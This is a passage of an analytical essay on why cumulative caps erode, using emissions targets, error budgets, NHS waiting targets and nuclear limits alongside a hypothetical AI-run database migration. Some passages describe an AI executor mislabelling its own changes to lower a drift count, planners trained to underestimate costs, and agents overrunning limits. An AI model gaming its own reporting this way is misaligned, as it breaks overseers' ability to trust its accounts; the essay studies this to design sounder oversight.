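The scientific case for treating methane separately is that it breaks down in roughly a decade, so steady emissions keep the amount in the air, and the warming it causes, roughly steady. A limit on the yearly rate therefore makes more sense for methane than for carbon dioxide. The New Zealand Government (2025) relied on a review panel that asked what target would be consistent with "no additional warming" compared with 2017. The panel could work out what it takes to avoid extra warming, but whether New Zealand should accept the warming its herds were already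 causing in 2017 is not a scientific question.

Todd McClay, the agriculture minister, said in Inside Government's *New ‘sensible’ methane target set* that the change gave farmers certainty and a clear path. A farmers' representative told Just Food that the new target matched what research showed farmers had to do to stop adding to warming. The defenders didn't base their case on New Zealand being about to miss the old target, which was 25 years away. Critics saw lobbying behind the change, and WWF New Zealand's *Government ‘burns down climate architecture’ with reckless methane target* calls it "regulatory capture" and a betrayal of the country's commitments under the Paris Agreement. InfrastructureNews' *Spinning the justification* (2025) makes a narrower objection that is harder to answer. The government had pointed to its investment in tools for cutting methane, but better tools are a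 reason to keep a target.

The rest of the package relied less on methane science. The Ministry for the Environment announced that the government would wait until the end of 2027, instead of the end of 2025, to set the country's fourth emissions budget and decide whether to change the first three. According to RMLA's *New methane target set in Parliament*, the Act also ended the requirement for emissions trading scheme settings to match the country's Paris pledge.

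### Keeping the old count beside the new

Redefining is probably the hardest of these changes to notice. A new schedule includes a date, and an exemption usually has to name what it exempts. Redefining a target can mean changing only a utility factor, which is a coefficient in a technical annex. The figures before and after are both in grams per kilometre, so a graph can show them as one unbroken line. An exemption can become just as hard to notice if people stop measuring what they exempted.

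The obvious remedy is to keep publishing the old count next to the new one. The EU could print each carmaker's yearly average beside its three-year average, which would take almost no extra work, since the formula already needs the yearly figures. For plug-in hybrids it could give the official emissions under both utility factors, and for small electric cars the average with and without the multiplier. Scotland could show the sum of the abolished annual targets beside each budget. Readers could then see how much of an improvement came from lower emissions and how much from the new rules.

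The count under the old definition should continue until the original cap would have expired. If it stops after a year, a government only has to wait for it to end. The count also requires raw data, because nobody can recalculate a total under the old definition from figures that already use the new one.

Publishing both the old and new counts doesn't prevent regulators from loosening a target, and the old count is sometimes less accurate. If regulators discover that they have been overestimating how far plug-in hybrids drive on their batteries, the old figures are wrong. They are still worth publishing with the reason for the correction, so that readers can judge whether it explains the whole difference.

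### Relabelled, exempted and postponed drift

Each of these changes has an equivalent in the migration. After step 31 the executor has used 92 units and needs about 20 more, for a total of about 112.

The manager could redefine drift by declaring that some of it was in scope all along. Suppose merging the two address fields accounted for 12 units. If she decides that the plan's phrase "tidy up customer addresses" covers the merger, the count drops to 80, and the executor finishes at exactly 100. She could also exempt a class of actions. Of the 20 units to come, 15 are for adapting invoices and reports to the new customer numbers, so if she ruled that changes to documents don't count, the executor would finish at 97. Or she could reschedule those 15 units by moving them into a "clean-up phase" after step 40, with its own cap.

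| Change to the count | New count at step 40 | Old count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 112 |
| Merged address fields become part of the plan | 100 | 112 |
| Changes to documents no longer count | 97 | 112 |
| Invoices and reports move to a later phase | 97 | 97, then 112 after the clean-up |

The company ends up with the same database and the same 112 units of drift in every case, but any of the three changes lets it report that the migration stayed within its cap. If the harness counts drift at commitment, it has already set aside the 15 units for the invoices and should keep counting them against the original cap when the work moves to a later phase.

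A later phase can also be legitimate, like the EU's averaging. The manager could let the executor reach 112 at step 40 and require it to undo 12 units in five further steps. That would bring the total back to the cap, if the executor can reverse that much. However, the company will already have its working database by then and will gain nothing more from the clean-up, so it will be most tempted to drop the last steps.

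An executor may be able to relabel its own drift, whereas a carmaker can't change its own utility factor. If the harness relies on the executor's description of each step, the executor can record a change to the billing system as "required for import", and the count goes down without anybody amending anything. A separate system should therefore compare the work with the approved plan. The harness should also keep a raw log of every change and a copy of every version of the counting rules. At each checkpoint, it can apply the original and current rules to the same log and show the reviewer both totals. If the company approves a new plan halfway through, the original plan should stay in the comparison, because otherwise everything the executor has done so far could become part of the plan.

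## Why a cap gives way when it is reached

A cap can give way even if it was set at the right number and the person in charge of it is sensible. In the migration, the company breaks even at exactly 100 units of drift, because it gains 450, spends 150 on labour and loses 3 for each unit. It therefore has good reason to refuse a plan that needs more than 100 units. Yet a manager who makes no mistakes will still raise the cap at step 31.

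### A bad plan that is worth finishing

Suppose the company knew before step 1 that the plan would need 112 units. The plan would be worth

$$450 - (3 \times 112) - 150 = -36,$$

and the manager would refuse it. After step 31 she faces a different calculation. The company has already paid for 92 units of drift and 120 of labour, and nothing she decides will bring that back. Finishing brings in 450 and costs another 60 for drift and 30 for labour, so it is worth 360. Stopping is worth nothing. She raises the cap.

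She would do the same for a much larger excess. Finishing is worthwhile as long as the remaining drift costs less than 420, which allows up to 140 further units. An executor with this information could ask for far more than 20. The limit she would actually enforce at step 31 is therefore 232 units, and a plan that used them all would leave the company 396 worse off than if the plan had never started.

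This isn't the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people carry on with a project because they have already spent so much on it. The manager ignores what the company has spent, as she should. But a half-finished plan then looks better than it did at the start, because much of its cost is in the past and all of its benefit is still to come. If $V$ is the value of the whole plan and $K_t$ is what the company has spent on drift and labour by step $t$, the value of finishing from there is

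$$F_t = V + K_t.$$

For a bad plan, $V$ is negative, but $K_t$ grows with every step. Suppose the first ten steps use 30 units of drift and 40 of labour, spread evenly.

| | Already spent | Value of finishing from here | Overall result if finished | Overall result if stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 0 | −36 | −36 | 0 |
| After step 3 | 39 | 3 | −36 | −39 |
| After step 10 | 130 | 94 | −36 | −130 |
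| After step 31 | 396 | 360 | −36 | −396 |

By step 3, the company would already rather finish than stop. The manager is less tempted at a step 10 review than at a step 31 review, but still has to turn down 94 to hold the cap.

She may also have to raise the cap more than once. If the executor uses its 20 extra units and 30 more of labour, then needs the same again, finishing is again worth a net 360. Five such extensions would cost 450, as much as the migration is worth, even though each would have been justified when she granted it.

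### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explained how a series of correct decisions can produce a bad result. One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people do build there, the best thing the government can do is protect them with dams and levees. People who know this build their houses, and the government then builds the dams. They would have stayed away if they had been sure that the government wouldn't protect them.

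Patents pose the same problem. Once somebody has invented a drug, society gains if anyone may copy it, so a government that always did what was best at the time would cancel the patent. Few people would then pay to develop the next invention.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each decision is the best one available when the time comes, given everything that has happened and given that later decisions will follow the same principle. They compare it with the policy that somebody would choose at the start if it could bind everyone afterwards. In their two-period version, $x_1$ is what people do first, $\pi_2$ is the policy that follows, $x_2$ is how people respond to it, and $S$ is the benefit to society. A policymaker who waits until the second period takes $x_1$ as fixed and chooses $\pi_2$ so that

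$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial \pi_2} = 0.$$

A policymaker who could choose $\pi_2$ in advance would include one more term:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial x_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left(\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right) = 0.$$

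The extra term is the effect of the expected policy on what people do beforehand, multiplied by the value of that effect. In the migration, $\pi_2$ is the decision about the cap at step 31, and $x_1$ is the planner's decision to submit the plan. $\pi_2$ is closer to a yes-or-no choice than to a smooth one, but the same effect is still left out. By step 31 the planner has already submitted the plan, so the manager has no reason to consider how her answer, had the planner expected it, would have affected that decision.

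The extra term disappears if nobody's earlier behaviour depends on what they expect to happen to the cap. The manager is then playing what Kydland and Prescott call a game against nature, and she should do whatever is best at the time. If earlier behaviour does depend on those expectations, she is dealing with planners who adjust to her. The result holds even if they can only partly predict what she will do.

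Kydland and Prescott do not blame the policymaker. She takes the entire future into account, and the case against giving her discretion does not assume that policymakers are "stupid or evil". In a later chapter, they explain that if somebody works out the best plan again after the first period, taking past decisions as given, the new plan conflicts with the original one.

The timing of the budget holder's decision therefore matters. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) models a government that wants to limit its own spending but is tempted to overspend once it learns each year's needs. In the model, if one year's needs reveal nothing about the next, a government that could rewrite its rule before each new year would keep choosing the rule it would have picked at the outset. The manager is in a similar position between migrations. She doesn't know which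 of them will run over, and she would set the cap at 100 again. The model's result no longer holds when needs persist from year to year, so it may also fail for a company whose databases are all in equally poor condition.

### The soft budget constraint

Economists who studied socialist firms found the same problem. János Kornai observed that state-owned firms could make losses year after year because the state always covered them, and he called this a soft budget constraint. *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) defines it as a situation in which an enterprise, once under way, can extract more money than anybody would have thought efficient at the start. The idea has since spread well beyond socialism, and Kornai (2014), in *The soft budget constraint*, objects to confining it to loss-making socialist firms.

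Vahabi, in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, notes that the term refers to repeated rescues that managers come to expect, so a single bail-out does not qualify. By this standard, one override in one migration doesn't make the company's cap soft. Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, treats softness as a matter of degree, with the constraint becoming softer as an outside rescue seems more likely to the firm.

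Kornai attributed the soft budget constraint to paternalism: the authorities felt responsible for their firms and would not let them fail. *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40* argues that there were stronger reasons. The cause matters for an AI executor's cap because a company could avoid paternalism by giving the decision to somebody with no sympathy for the project. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that this might not help, since a lender interested only in profit can also end up not letting its borrowers fail.

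In their model, an entrepreneur with no money of her own asks a bank to finance a project. Every project uses one unit of capital per period and returns nothing until it is complete. A good project takes one period and a poor one takes two, but the bank can't tell them apart until it has lent the first unit. Suppose a poor project would eventually return 1.5 to the bank, after the cost of supervising it. The bank would never knowingly start such a project, because it needs 2 units of capital. Halfway through, however, the bank would lose 1 by stopping and only 0.5 by lending another unit, so it lends. The same happens for any return between 1 and 2.

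The problem gets worse if the bank also counts the entrepreneur's own benefit from completing the project, because it will then rescue projects that a profit-seeking bank would have abandoned. Likewise, a manager who cares about her team's satisfaction in a finished migration would have raised the cap even if finishing had required more than 140 further units.

In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the threat of stopping a poor project would deter an entrepreneur who gains privately from completing it, say in reputation or perks, but loses if the bank stops it. She applies for the loan only because she expects a rescue. The threat makes no difference to an entrepreneur who gains even from a stopped project, because she will apply anyway, or to one who would lose even from a completed project, because she never applies.

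Combining this with Kornai's probability gives a rough idea of how firm a cap has to be. If a planner gains 10 when its bad plan is completed and loses 5 when the company stops it, the planner can expect to gain from submitting the plan whenever the chance of a raise is above one in three. The company could therefore make some exceptions without encouraging every bad plan. But if the planner is an AI system that the company rewards in training whenever a manager picks its proposal, it receives the reward before step 1. Firmness at step 31 will then deter it only if the company makes the reward depend on how the migration turns out.

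### The premises

Applied to the migration, the argument needs five premises:

1. The company would be better off if nobody submitted the bad plan.
2. When it approves a plan, it can't tell a bad one from a good one.
3. By the time it can, finishing is worth more than stopping.
4. The budget holder is free to do whatever is best at that point.
5. The planner expects her to do so, gains if the company finishes the plan, and would lose if the company stopped it.

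It follows that planners submit bad plans, the company approves them, and the budget holder raises the cap.

The budget holder's freedom to raise the cap and the value of finishing are enough to explain why the cap gives way. A firm cap would have been better only because the planner plans differently when expecting it to hold. Otherwise the company would get the same bad plans whether or not it held to the cap, and raising it would be the right policy.

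### What holding firm is worth

Suppose half of the plans that planners could submit are good ones that need 80 units of drift, and half are bad ones that need 112. A good plan is worth $450 - 240 - 150 = 60$, and a bad one is worth −36. If the company always raises the cap, planners submit both kinds, and the average is 12 per plan. If the company holds the cap and planners therefore submit only the good plans, the average is 30, counting each unsubmitted plan as zero.

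Holding firm is expensive when a bad plan arrives anyway, because the company then has to stop it after step 31 and loses 396. If planners still submit a share $q$ of the bad plans, the average under a firm cap is

$$30 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 396q = 30 - 198q.$$

This is better than 12 only if $q$ is below 1 in 11. That threshold is the loss from finishing a bad plan divided by the loss from stopping it, or 36/396, so it does not depend on the half-and-half mix. A firm cap would therefore benefit the company only if it deterred more than 90 per cent of bad plans.

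If the company can identify a bad plan after step 10, it loses 130 by stopping it then, and the threshold rises considerably, to 36/130, or about 28 per cent. However, forecasts made at step 10 will sometimes wrongly classify a good plan as bad. If the good plan has used as much by then as a bad one, stopping it turns a gain of 60 into a loss of 130. Even if planners submitted no bad plans, the company could tolerate this mistake with only about 19 per cent of good plans.

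The threshold also depends on how bad the bad plans are. A plan that needs 160 units is worth −180. If it has also cost 396 by the time the company stops it, holding firm is worthwhile as long as planners submit fewer than 45 per cent of such plans. The manager would still be tempted to let it finish, since the last 68 units would be worth 216. So a firm cap is easier to justify as protection against plans that run far over than against plans that run slightly over.

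If more than five in eight plans were bad, the average value of always raising the cap would fall below zero. A company that couldn't hold its cap would then do better to approve no migrations at all, even though it would lose the good plans too.

### Planners who err in good faith

The calculation so far assumes that a planner recognises a bad plan and can choose not to submit it. Often, though, the planner will be wrong about how much drift the plan needs, and the threat of stopping can't deter a planner that believes its plan will take 80 units. If all bad plans were honest mistakes, planners would submit every one, and the average under a firm cap would be $30 - 198 = -168$, compared with 12 if the company always gave way. Even if the threat deterred every planner that knew better, a firm cap would do at least as well as always giving way only if honest mistakes made up no more than 1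 in 11 bad plans.

An open agency produces such mistakes without bad faith, because the manager picks one proposal out of many. Ten planners might each propose a plan that really needs 100 units, with honest estimates that err by up to 20 in either direction. If the errors are spread evenly, the lowest estimate will be about 84 on average. A manager who picks the plan with the lowest estimate will usually pick one that needs more than estimated, although none of the planners is biased. Critics who correct the estimates before approval would help more here than a firmer cap.

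A planner that knows it might be wrong may also hold back a good plan for fear that the company will stop it. If a firm cap deterred every bad plan but also 30 per cent of the good ones, the average would fall from 30 to 21, and the share of bad plans the company could tolerate would fall from about 9 per cent to about 4.5 per cent.

Dewatripont and Maskin found a similar effect when they added a third kind of project, which is slow but very profitable and looks just like a poor one halfway through. If entrepreneurs expect lenders to stop any unfinished project, the capable ones choose quick, modest projects instead. In their model, this can happen however few poor entrepreneurs there are. A company with a firm cap might likewise receive only cautious plans and never learn about the more profitable ones it missed.

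It is also unclear whether AI planners respond to a cap in the way the argument requires. A planner that begins every task without any record of earlier ones can't know that the company always raises the cap, but it could come to exploit this without reasoning about it. Kydland and Prescott suppose that people who don't understand an economy will grope their way towards the behaviour that suits its policies, and training could lead a planner to such behaviour in the same way. If the company rewards planners for completed migrations and always raises the cap, a planner that underestimates drift wins more approvals than an accurate one and is not penalised. After enough rounds, the planners in use will be those that underestimate drift.

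The executor may also respond to the threat of being stopped. Dewatripont and Maskin note that their result still holds if a project's length depends on the entrepreneur's unseen effort. The threat of stopping the project then makes her work faster. Suppose the same plan needs 80 units with a careful executor and 112 with a careless one. The company then gains 96 from care, but a cap that always rises gives the executor no reason to be careful. This again requires an executor whose behaviour changes when it expects to be stopped. The agents in Heng's experiment mostly ran past their limit while watching the live count, which is not encouraging, although nobody had trained them on the consequences.

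### Reputation across repeated tasks

A company that expects many more migrations might stop this one to show planners that it will enforce its caps. Maskin concedes that a reputation for toughness could be enough to deter poor projects. The models he reviews assume that reputation fails, and he admits that they do not explain why.

The migration gives some idea of when it would fail. Suppose that a single refusal at step 31 would convince every planner for good. By refusing, the company gives up the 360 it would have gained by finishing. The average then rises by 18 per plan, from 12 to 30, so the company needs 20 more plans to recover the loss. If planners still submitted 5 per cent of the bad plans by mistake, the gain would shrink to about 8 per plan, and the company would need 45. Refusing at step 10 gives up only 94, which the company would recover in six more plans without those mistakes.

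Few companies move their customer database 20 times. But a company that gives AI systems hundreds of similar tasks a month could recover 360 quickly if planners treat a refusal in one task as evidence about the others. The company would have to arrange this, for example by giving planners the record of past refusals or training them on it. Reputation might therefore work better for an AI executor's cap than it has for governments, which face these decisions less often and with much more at stake each time.

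However, the person who refuses may not be the one who benefits. Halac and Yared assume that governments give too much weight to the present, and one reason they offer is that politicians may be out of office when the benefits of restraint arrive. A manager who expects to change jobs, and so counts the company's future gains at half their value, would need 40 more plans to justify refusing.

In a later paper, *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Self-Enforcement* (2017), Halac and Yared ask what limit a government would keep if nobody could force it to. They mention that France and Germany broke the European Union's deficit limit in 2003 without sanctions. In their model, a limit holds only if the government prefers keeping it to being punished for breaking it, and if later governments would carry out the punishment. If the available punishment is too weak to support the ideal limit, society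 can set a looser limit that the government will always keep, or a tighter one that the government will break, accepting the punishment, when its needs are unusually great. The tighter limit is better when such needs are rare and the bias towards the present is strong.

If the company raises the cap, planners stop believing in it and the average falls back from 30 to 12. Nobody has to impose this punishment, because once planners expect the cap to rise, they submit bad plans, which give the manager good reason to raise it. But the company loses only 18 per plan, and the loss builds slowly, whereas the 360 is available now.

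### The value of partial work

The example has so far assumed that an unfinished migration is worth nothing. Dewatripont and Maskin assume the same about their projects, and much of the temptation comes from this assumption. Suppose instead that the company moves its customers one region at a time, with four regions of ten steps each, and can run the old and new databases side by side. Each region is worth a quarter of 450, or 112.50, as soon as it is live. After step 31, three regions are live and the company already has about 338 of the 450.

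Finishing now adds 112.50 and still costs 90, so it is worth about 22 instead of 360. The manager would still prefer to finish, but two further plans would be enough to make up for what she loses by refusing. Stopping the bad plan loses about 58 overall instead of 396. The company can then keep refusing profitably even if planners still submit up to 61 per cent of the bad plans, so honest mistakes are much less of an obstacle.

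The premise that unfinished work is worthless is probably the easiest for a company to change, since it can ask for plans that deliver something at each checkpoint. Some tasks can't be divided this way, and running two databases side by side has costs that these figures leave out. If the company rewards planners for each finished region, stopping also becomes less painful for them, so more of them may take a chance on a bad plan.

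Planners may also prefer a plan that can't be divided. Maskin describes a model by Segal in which a monopolist turns down a free investment that would make it profitable, because the government will then pay it a subsidy larger than the lost profit. A planner that expects the manager to weigh finishing against stopping has a similar reason to schedule the work so that nothing functions until step 40.

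## When loosening a cap is justified: reliability targets and safety limits

So far 100 units has been the right cap for the migration, because the company breaks even at exactly that total. But the company could easily have got the number wrong. It rests on estimates of the migration's value, the cost of labour and the cost of each unit of drift:

$$C = \frac{450 - 150}{3} = 100.$$

If a unit of drift really costs 2.50, the cap should have been 120, and if it costs 4, the cap should have been 75. A budget holder who discovers either mistake should correct the cap.

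A correction moves the cap to where the company would have set it before step 1 if it had known what it knows now. Erosion loosens the cap because the total has come close to it. Either can raise a cap from 100 to 120, and the same decision can involve both, because people look hardest for mistakes in a cap when it restricts them.

### Error budgets

Companies that run online services revise their caps often, and some publish the rules they use. They begin with a reliability target, the share of time or requests for which the service should work. The error budget is the remainder. With a target of 99.9 per cent over 28 days, the service may fail for 0.1 per cent of 40,320 minutes, or 40.3 minutes. Lowering the target to 99.5 per cent allows 201.6 minutes of downtime, five times as much.

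*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is Google's model policy for an imaginary online game. If the game has exceeded its error budget over the past four weeks, the team halts all releases and other changes, except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent faults, until the service is back within its target. Changes cause roughly 70 per cent of Google's outages, so the halt removes a major source of the failures that used up the budget.

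A company can keep to this policy more easily than Congress can keep to the debt ceiling. During a halt, players can still play the existing game, and the company only goes some weeks without new features. The budget also refills, because each outage drops out of the count after 28 days. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, prefer this rolling window to calendar months. Under a monthly budget, a team that exceeds it on day 1 can't release features for the rest of the month, while one that exceeds it on day 28 may not have to stop, because the count is about to reset.

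If developers keep writing features while releases are halted, the unreleased changes pile up and cause a run of failures when they all go out. Some Google teams therefore halt less readily. Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, work through a case in which another team's faulty software makes half of all requests fail for an hour. That outage uses 70 per cent of a 30-day budget, and ordinary background errors use up the rest. The team keeps releasing because it knows the cause and the fault is gone. It halts only when the budget has run out and nobody has found the cause. This is sensible, since a halt would do little about a fault that is already fixed, but it makes the 30-day budget a weaker limit than the model policy implies.

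Thurgood's policy also corrects for counting mistakes in both directions. If the budget ran out because of errors that affected no users, the team may keep working on new features. If the service stayed within budget only because real errors went uncounted, the team must work on reliability as though it had exceeded the budget. None of the redefinitions in the emissions cases included a corresponding requirement to look for emissions that the old rules had missed.

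### When Google accepts a looser target

Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter on setting reliability targets, or service-level objectives (SLOs), advises teams to consider customer satisfaction as well as whether the service met its target. The table simplifies this advice by leaving out most of a third factor, the amount of manual work the service needs.

| | Customers satisfied | Customers dissatisfied |
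|---|---|---|
| Target met | Release faster, or move engineers elsewhere | Tighten the target |
| Target missed | Loosen the target | Keep the target and improve the service or its alerts |

Missing a target therefore justifies loosening it only if customers are satisfied with the service. Their satisfaction is evidence about harm that comes from outside the count. The guidance makes one exception. If a service meets its target and satisfies its customers but needs a great deal of manual work, the team may loosen the target temporarily while it fixes the cause.

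Users can seem satisfied when they aren't, though. Google describes a team that slows its pages down by 50 milliseconds, sees no fall in sales and concludes that its target was too strict. The users may have been annoyed but had nowhere else to go, and they will leave when a competitor appears. Google recommends such experiments only to teams with error budget to spare. In the migration, the company could check its estimate of 3 per unit by adding up the repairs and staff time that the first 30 units of drift have required.

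Google also lets people argue that a target is too burdensome, mostly while they are still agreeing on the policy. Engineers can ask for a looser target if they could defend the proposed one only by exhausting themselves, and developers can do so if it would slow new features too much. That is fair, because a good cap depends on the burden it imposes as well as on what it prevents. But if the budget runs out and somebody disputes whether to apply the policy, Google advises returning to the approval stage. This is a weakness, because a team that dislikes a halt can then reopen the target when it most wants a looser one.

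GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets* shows how one software company handles such requests. Its normal target is 99.95 per cent, which allows 20 minutes of failure in 28 days. One group has a temporary target of 99.79 per cent, or about 85 minutes, so that it can concentrate on long-term work to help the platform grow. GitLab presents this as an exception and doesn't claim that outages harm customers any less in the meantime. The exception is due for review on 30 April 2026, or sooner if the group's share of traffic passes 5 per cent. The traffic condition is a good one because each failure affects more people as traffic grows.

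### The four-hour target in English hospitals

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has a similar target for its accident and emergency (A&E) departments. It is based on the share of patients who go home, move elsewhere or get a hospital bed within four hours of arriving. In February 2002 a health minister told Parliament that the share was 77 per cent and that the NHS was on track to reach the target by 2004 (Hansard, 2002).

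| Goal set | Share within four hours | Due |
|---|---|---|
| NHS Plan, 2000 | 100% | 2004 |
| Before the deadline | 98% | 2004 |
| 2010 | 95% | every month |
| December 2022 | 76% | March 2024 |
| Guidance for 2024/25 | 78% | March 2025 |
| June 2025 | 78% | March 2026 |
| October 2025 | 82% | March 2027 |
| October 2025 | 85% | average for 2028/29 |

The early changes had a clinical argument behind them. Some patients are better off being observed in A&E for longer than four hours, and a strict target gives hospitals a reason to hurry them out. Ministers used this argument when they lowered the target from 100 to 98 per cent. The King's Fund's *What's going on with A&E waiting times* records that they relaxed it again in 2010, raising the permitted share of longer stays from 2 to 5 per cent. Whether 5 per cent was the right figure is debatable.

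The later interim goals were different because the government started from what hospitals were achieving and asked for a little more. Nobody justified them by saying that long waits had become less harmful. Hospitals have missed the 95 per cent target nationally in every month since July 2015, according to The King's Fund's *Waiting times*. Nuffield Trust's *A&E waiting times* describes a March 2019 review that proposed replacing the target with several measures, including the average wait and the time to a first clinical assessment. These might well be better measures, but the NHS had by then been missing the existing target for more than three years. The government began to set interim goals after that review.

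The current goal, set in NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework*, is for every hospital trust to reach 82 per cent by March 2027. The national figure for March 2026 was 77.1 per cent, against a goal of 78 for that month, according to NHS England's *March was busiest month ever for A&Es amid meningitis outbreak* (2026). It was the best result since July 2021 and almost exactly what the minister had reported in 2002. A&E departments saw 2.43 million people that month, and roughly 556,000 of them stayed longer than four hours. A 95 per cent target would have allowed about 122,000.

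The interim goals can reasonably be defended because a hospital at 75 per cent would almost certainly miss a target of 95, but its managers can plan for 78. Demand has also grown. NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand* (2026) reports more than 2.5 million A&E attendances in October 2026, another record. The 95 per cent standard still exists, so anyone can see how far the interim goals fall short of it. The framework even includes an admission that parts of the NHS have "normalised" asking staff to deliver sub-optimal care.

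But the framework's goals for all patients stop at 85 per cent in 2028/29, which the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *NHSE’s three-year healthcare plan ‘offers no meaningful roadmap’ to tackle long waits* (2025) calls far short of the standard. A hospital deciding today how many staff and beds it will need in 2029 will plan for 85 per cent, so the 95 per cent standard is no longer a credible cap on long waits, even though nobody has repealed it.

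### Four tests

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any proposal to loosen a cap:

1. Is the new evidence about the harm, or about the cost of keeping to the cap?
2. Would the same evidence have moved the cap when there was plenty of headroom?
3. Could the review have tightened the cap?
4. Who produced the evidence?

The question about headroom matters most because it removes the effect described in the last section. At step 31, finishing the bad plan is worth 360 to the company, but only because most of the costs are in the past. Nobody would have set a higher cap before step 1 because of that figure, but they would have if they had discovered that each unit costs 2.50.

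Asking whether the evidence concerns harm is quicker but less reliable. Suppose that at step 25 the supplier of the old database announces that it will withdraw the product. Staying on the old database is now worse for the company, so the finished migration is worth 510 instead of 450. This evidence concerns what the company loses by keeping to the cap, but it would have justified a cap of 120 from the beginning, since $(510 - 150)/3 = 120$. Raising the cap to 120 is therefore a correction. Most complaints about such losses are not of this kind. The company knew before it started that stopping near the end would waste the work, so hearing it again at step 31 adds nothing.

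A review that could only have loosened the cap is suspect even if its evidence is good, for reasons worked out below. Someone other than the executor should check its finding that drift does little harm, just as a separate system should make its forecasts. The discussion of independent budget holders covers who should make the decision.

A company can justify loosening a cap only if it wrote down why it chose the original number. Google tells teams to record the reasons for a target, and to say so if the number was arbitrary. In one of its examples, a team measures a success rate of 97.123 per cent over four weeks and rounds it down to set a starting target of 97. Loosening that target later would not contradict any finding about what users need, because the team based the target only on measured performance.

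### The dose limit at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors lost their cooling. Japanese rules capped each worker's cumulative radiation dose during emergency work at 100 millisieverts (mSv). On 15 March, instruments near the third reactor showed 400 mSv an hour, so a worker there would reach the cap in 15 minutes.

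The government had raised the limit from 100 to 250 mSv the day before. Under the old limit, the plant might have run out of skilled workers while its reactors were melting. The government had learnt nothing new about radiation in those three days. By the usual rule of thumb, 1,000 mSv adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of dying of cancer, so the extra 150 mSv could add about 0.75 percentage points.

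The decision does badly on most of the tests. The evidence was about the cost of compliance. The ministries that wanted the change made the case for it, and the expert council that agreed had only hours to consider it. A review held on 14 March could not have led to a lower limit.

It does much better on the question about headroom. In 2007, with no particular plant in trouble, the International Commission on Radiological Protection had recommended reference levels of 500 or 1,000 mSv for urgent rescue work. Japanese officials asked in a quiet year to set a limit for an emergency with three reactors out of control would probably have chosen more than 100 mSv. The old limit was reasonable for ordinary emergencies but made no provision for one like this.

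How the government ended the higher limit also counts in its favour. It returned most new workers to 100 mSv in November 2011 and withdrew the special limit in December, after declaring the reactors stable, with a short extension for about 50 specialists. By then about 170 workers had exceeded 100 mSv, and six had exceeded 250 mSv, largely because they had inhaled radioactive iodine. Since 2016 Japanese rules have allowed 250 mSv in a severe nuclear accident for workers who are trained and consent. The 2011 limit did not require consent, which is perhaps the strongest criticism of it, since the workers bore the harm and other people got most of the benefit.

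Raising the dose limit at Fukushima looks like a justified exception. The government would have eroded the cap if it had kept the 250 mSv limit for routine work after the danger had passed.

### The embrittlement of reactor vessels

In a pressurised-water reactor, neutrons from the fuel strike the thick steel vessel around it and make the steel more brittle over decades. If cold emergency water floods a hot vessel that is still under pressure, the wall could crack. Engineers track the damage through a reference temperature, which indicates how warm the steel must be to resist cracking. This reference temperature rises as neutron damage accumulates, so a limit on it is a cumulative cap.

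In 1985 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set limits of 270°F for the plates and lengthwise welds of a vessel, and 300°F for welds around its circumference. In 2010 it added a rule, 10 CFR 50.61a, that operators may use instead. Under this rule, the limit for plates in a vessel of ordinary thickness is 356°F. By then, some plants were getting close to the old limits. The Palisades plant in Michigan was projected to reach its limit in 2017, and in 2015 it received permission to use the new rule, over the objections of environmental groups.

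The evidence behind the rule was about harm, although the change would look like erosion to anyone who saw only those numbers and dates. The NRC's earlier analysis had assumed large cracks in the worst places. Researchers later cut up vessels that had seen little or no service and found that most flaws were small and buried inside the steel, where they are less dangerous. They also had better models of how cracks spread. The new limits allow a higher temperature, but they correspond to a yearly chance of about one in a million that a crack goes right through the wall, down from the roughly five in a million that the NRC had previously accepted.

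The same findings would have been just as relevant to a new vessel with all its headroom left. The NRC started the research in the late 1990s, well before Palisades reached its limit, although it knew many operators wanted to run their plants for 60 years instead of 40. Its own research office led the work with national laboratories, using plant data from operators. Operators that choose the new rule must also inspect their vessels to check that the flaws match the assumptions.

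The research could have shown that the old limits were too lax, and the new rule is stricter on some points. Its limit is 269°F for lengthwise welds and 246°F for forged sections with a certain kind of crack, although the two rules calculate the temperature differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. But the new rule is voluntary, so each operator can use whichever of the two limits suits it better. There is a practical justification for this, because a compulsory rule would have forced plants with plenty of headroom to pay for extra inspections.

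Setting a cap at the higher of two estimates can loosen it even if both estimates are unbiased. Suppose the right cap is 100, and each estimate typically errs by 10 in either direction. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate will be 105.6 on average.

### How honest reviews push a cap upwards

The same thing happens when a company reviews a cap repeatedly and acts only on results that favour a higher one. Take a cap that starts at 100, which is also the right number. Each review produces a fresh estimate $X$ that is correct on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If the company adopts an estimate only when it is above the current cap, then the cap after $n$ reviews is

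$$C_n = \max(100, X_1, X_2, \dots, X_n).$$

With normally distributed and independent errors, the results are as follows.

| Reviews | Average cap | Chance that the cap is still 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 50% |
| 2 | 107 | 25% |
| 5 | 112 | 3% |
| 10 | 115 | 0.1% |

The bias comes entirely from ignoring the low estimates. No reviewer cheated, every increase had a genuine estimate behind it, and each of the five reviews could pass the tests about harm, headroom and who produced the evidence. With the cap at 112, the company would approve the plan from the last section that needs 112 units and loses 36.

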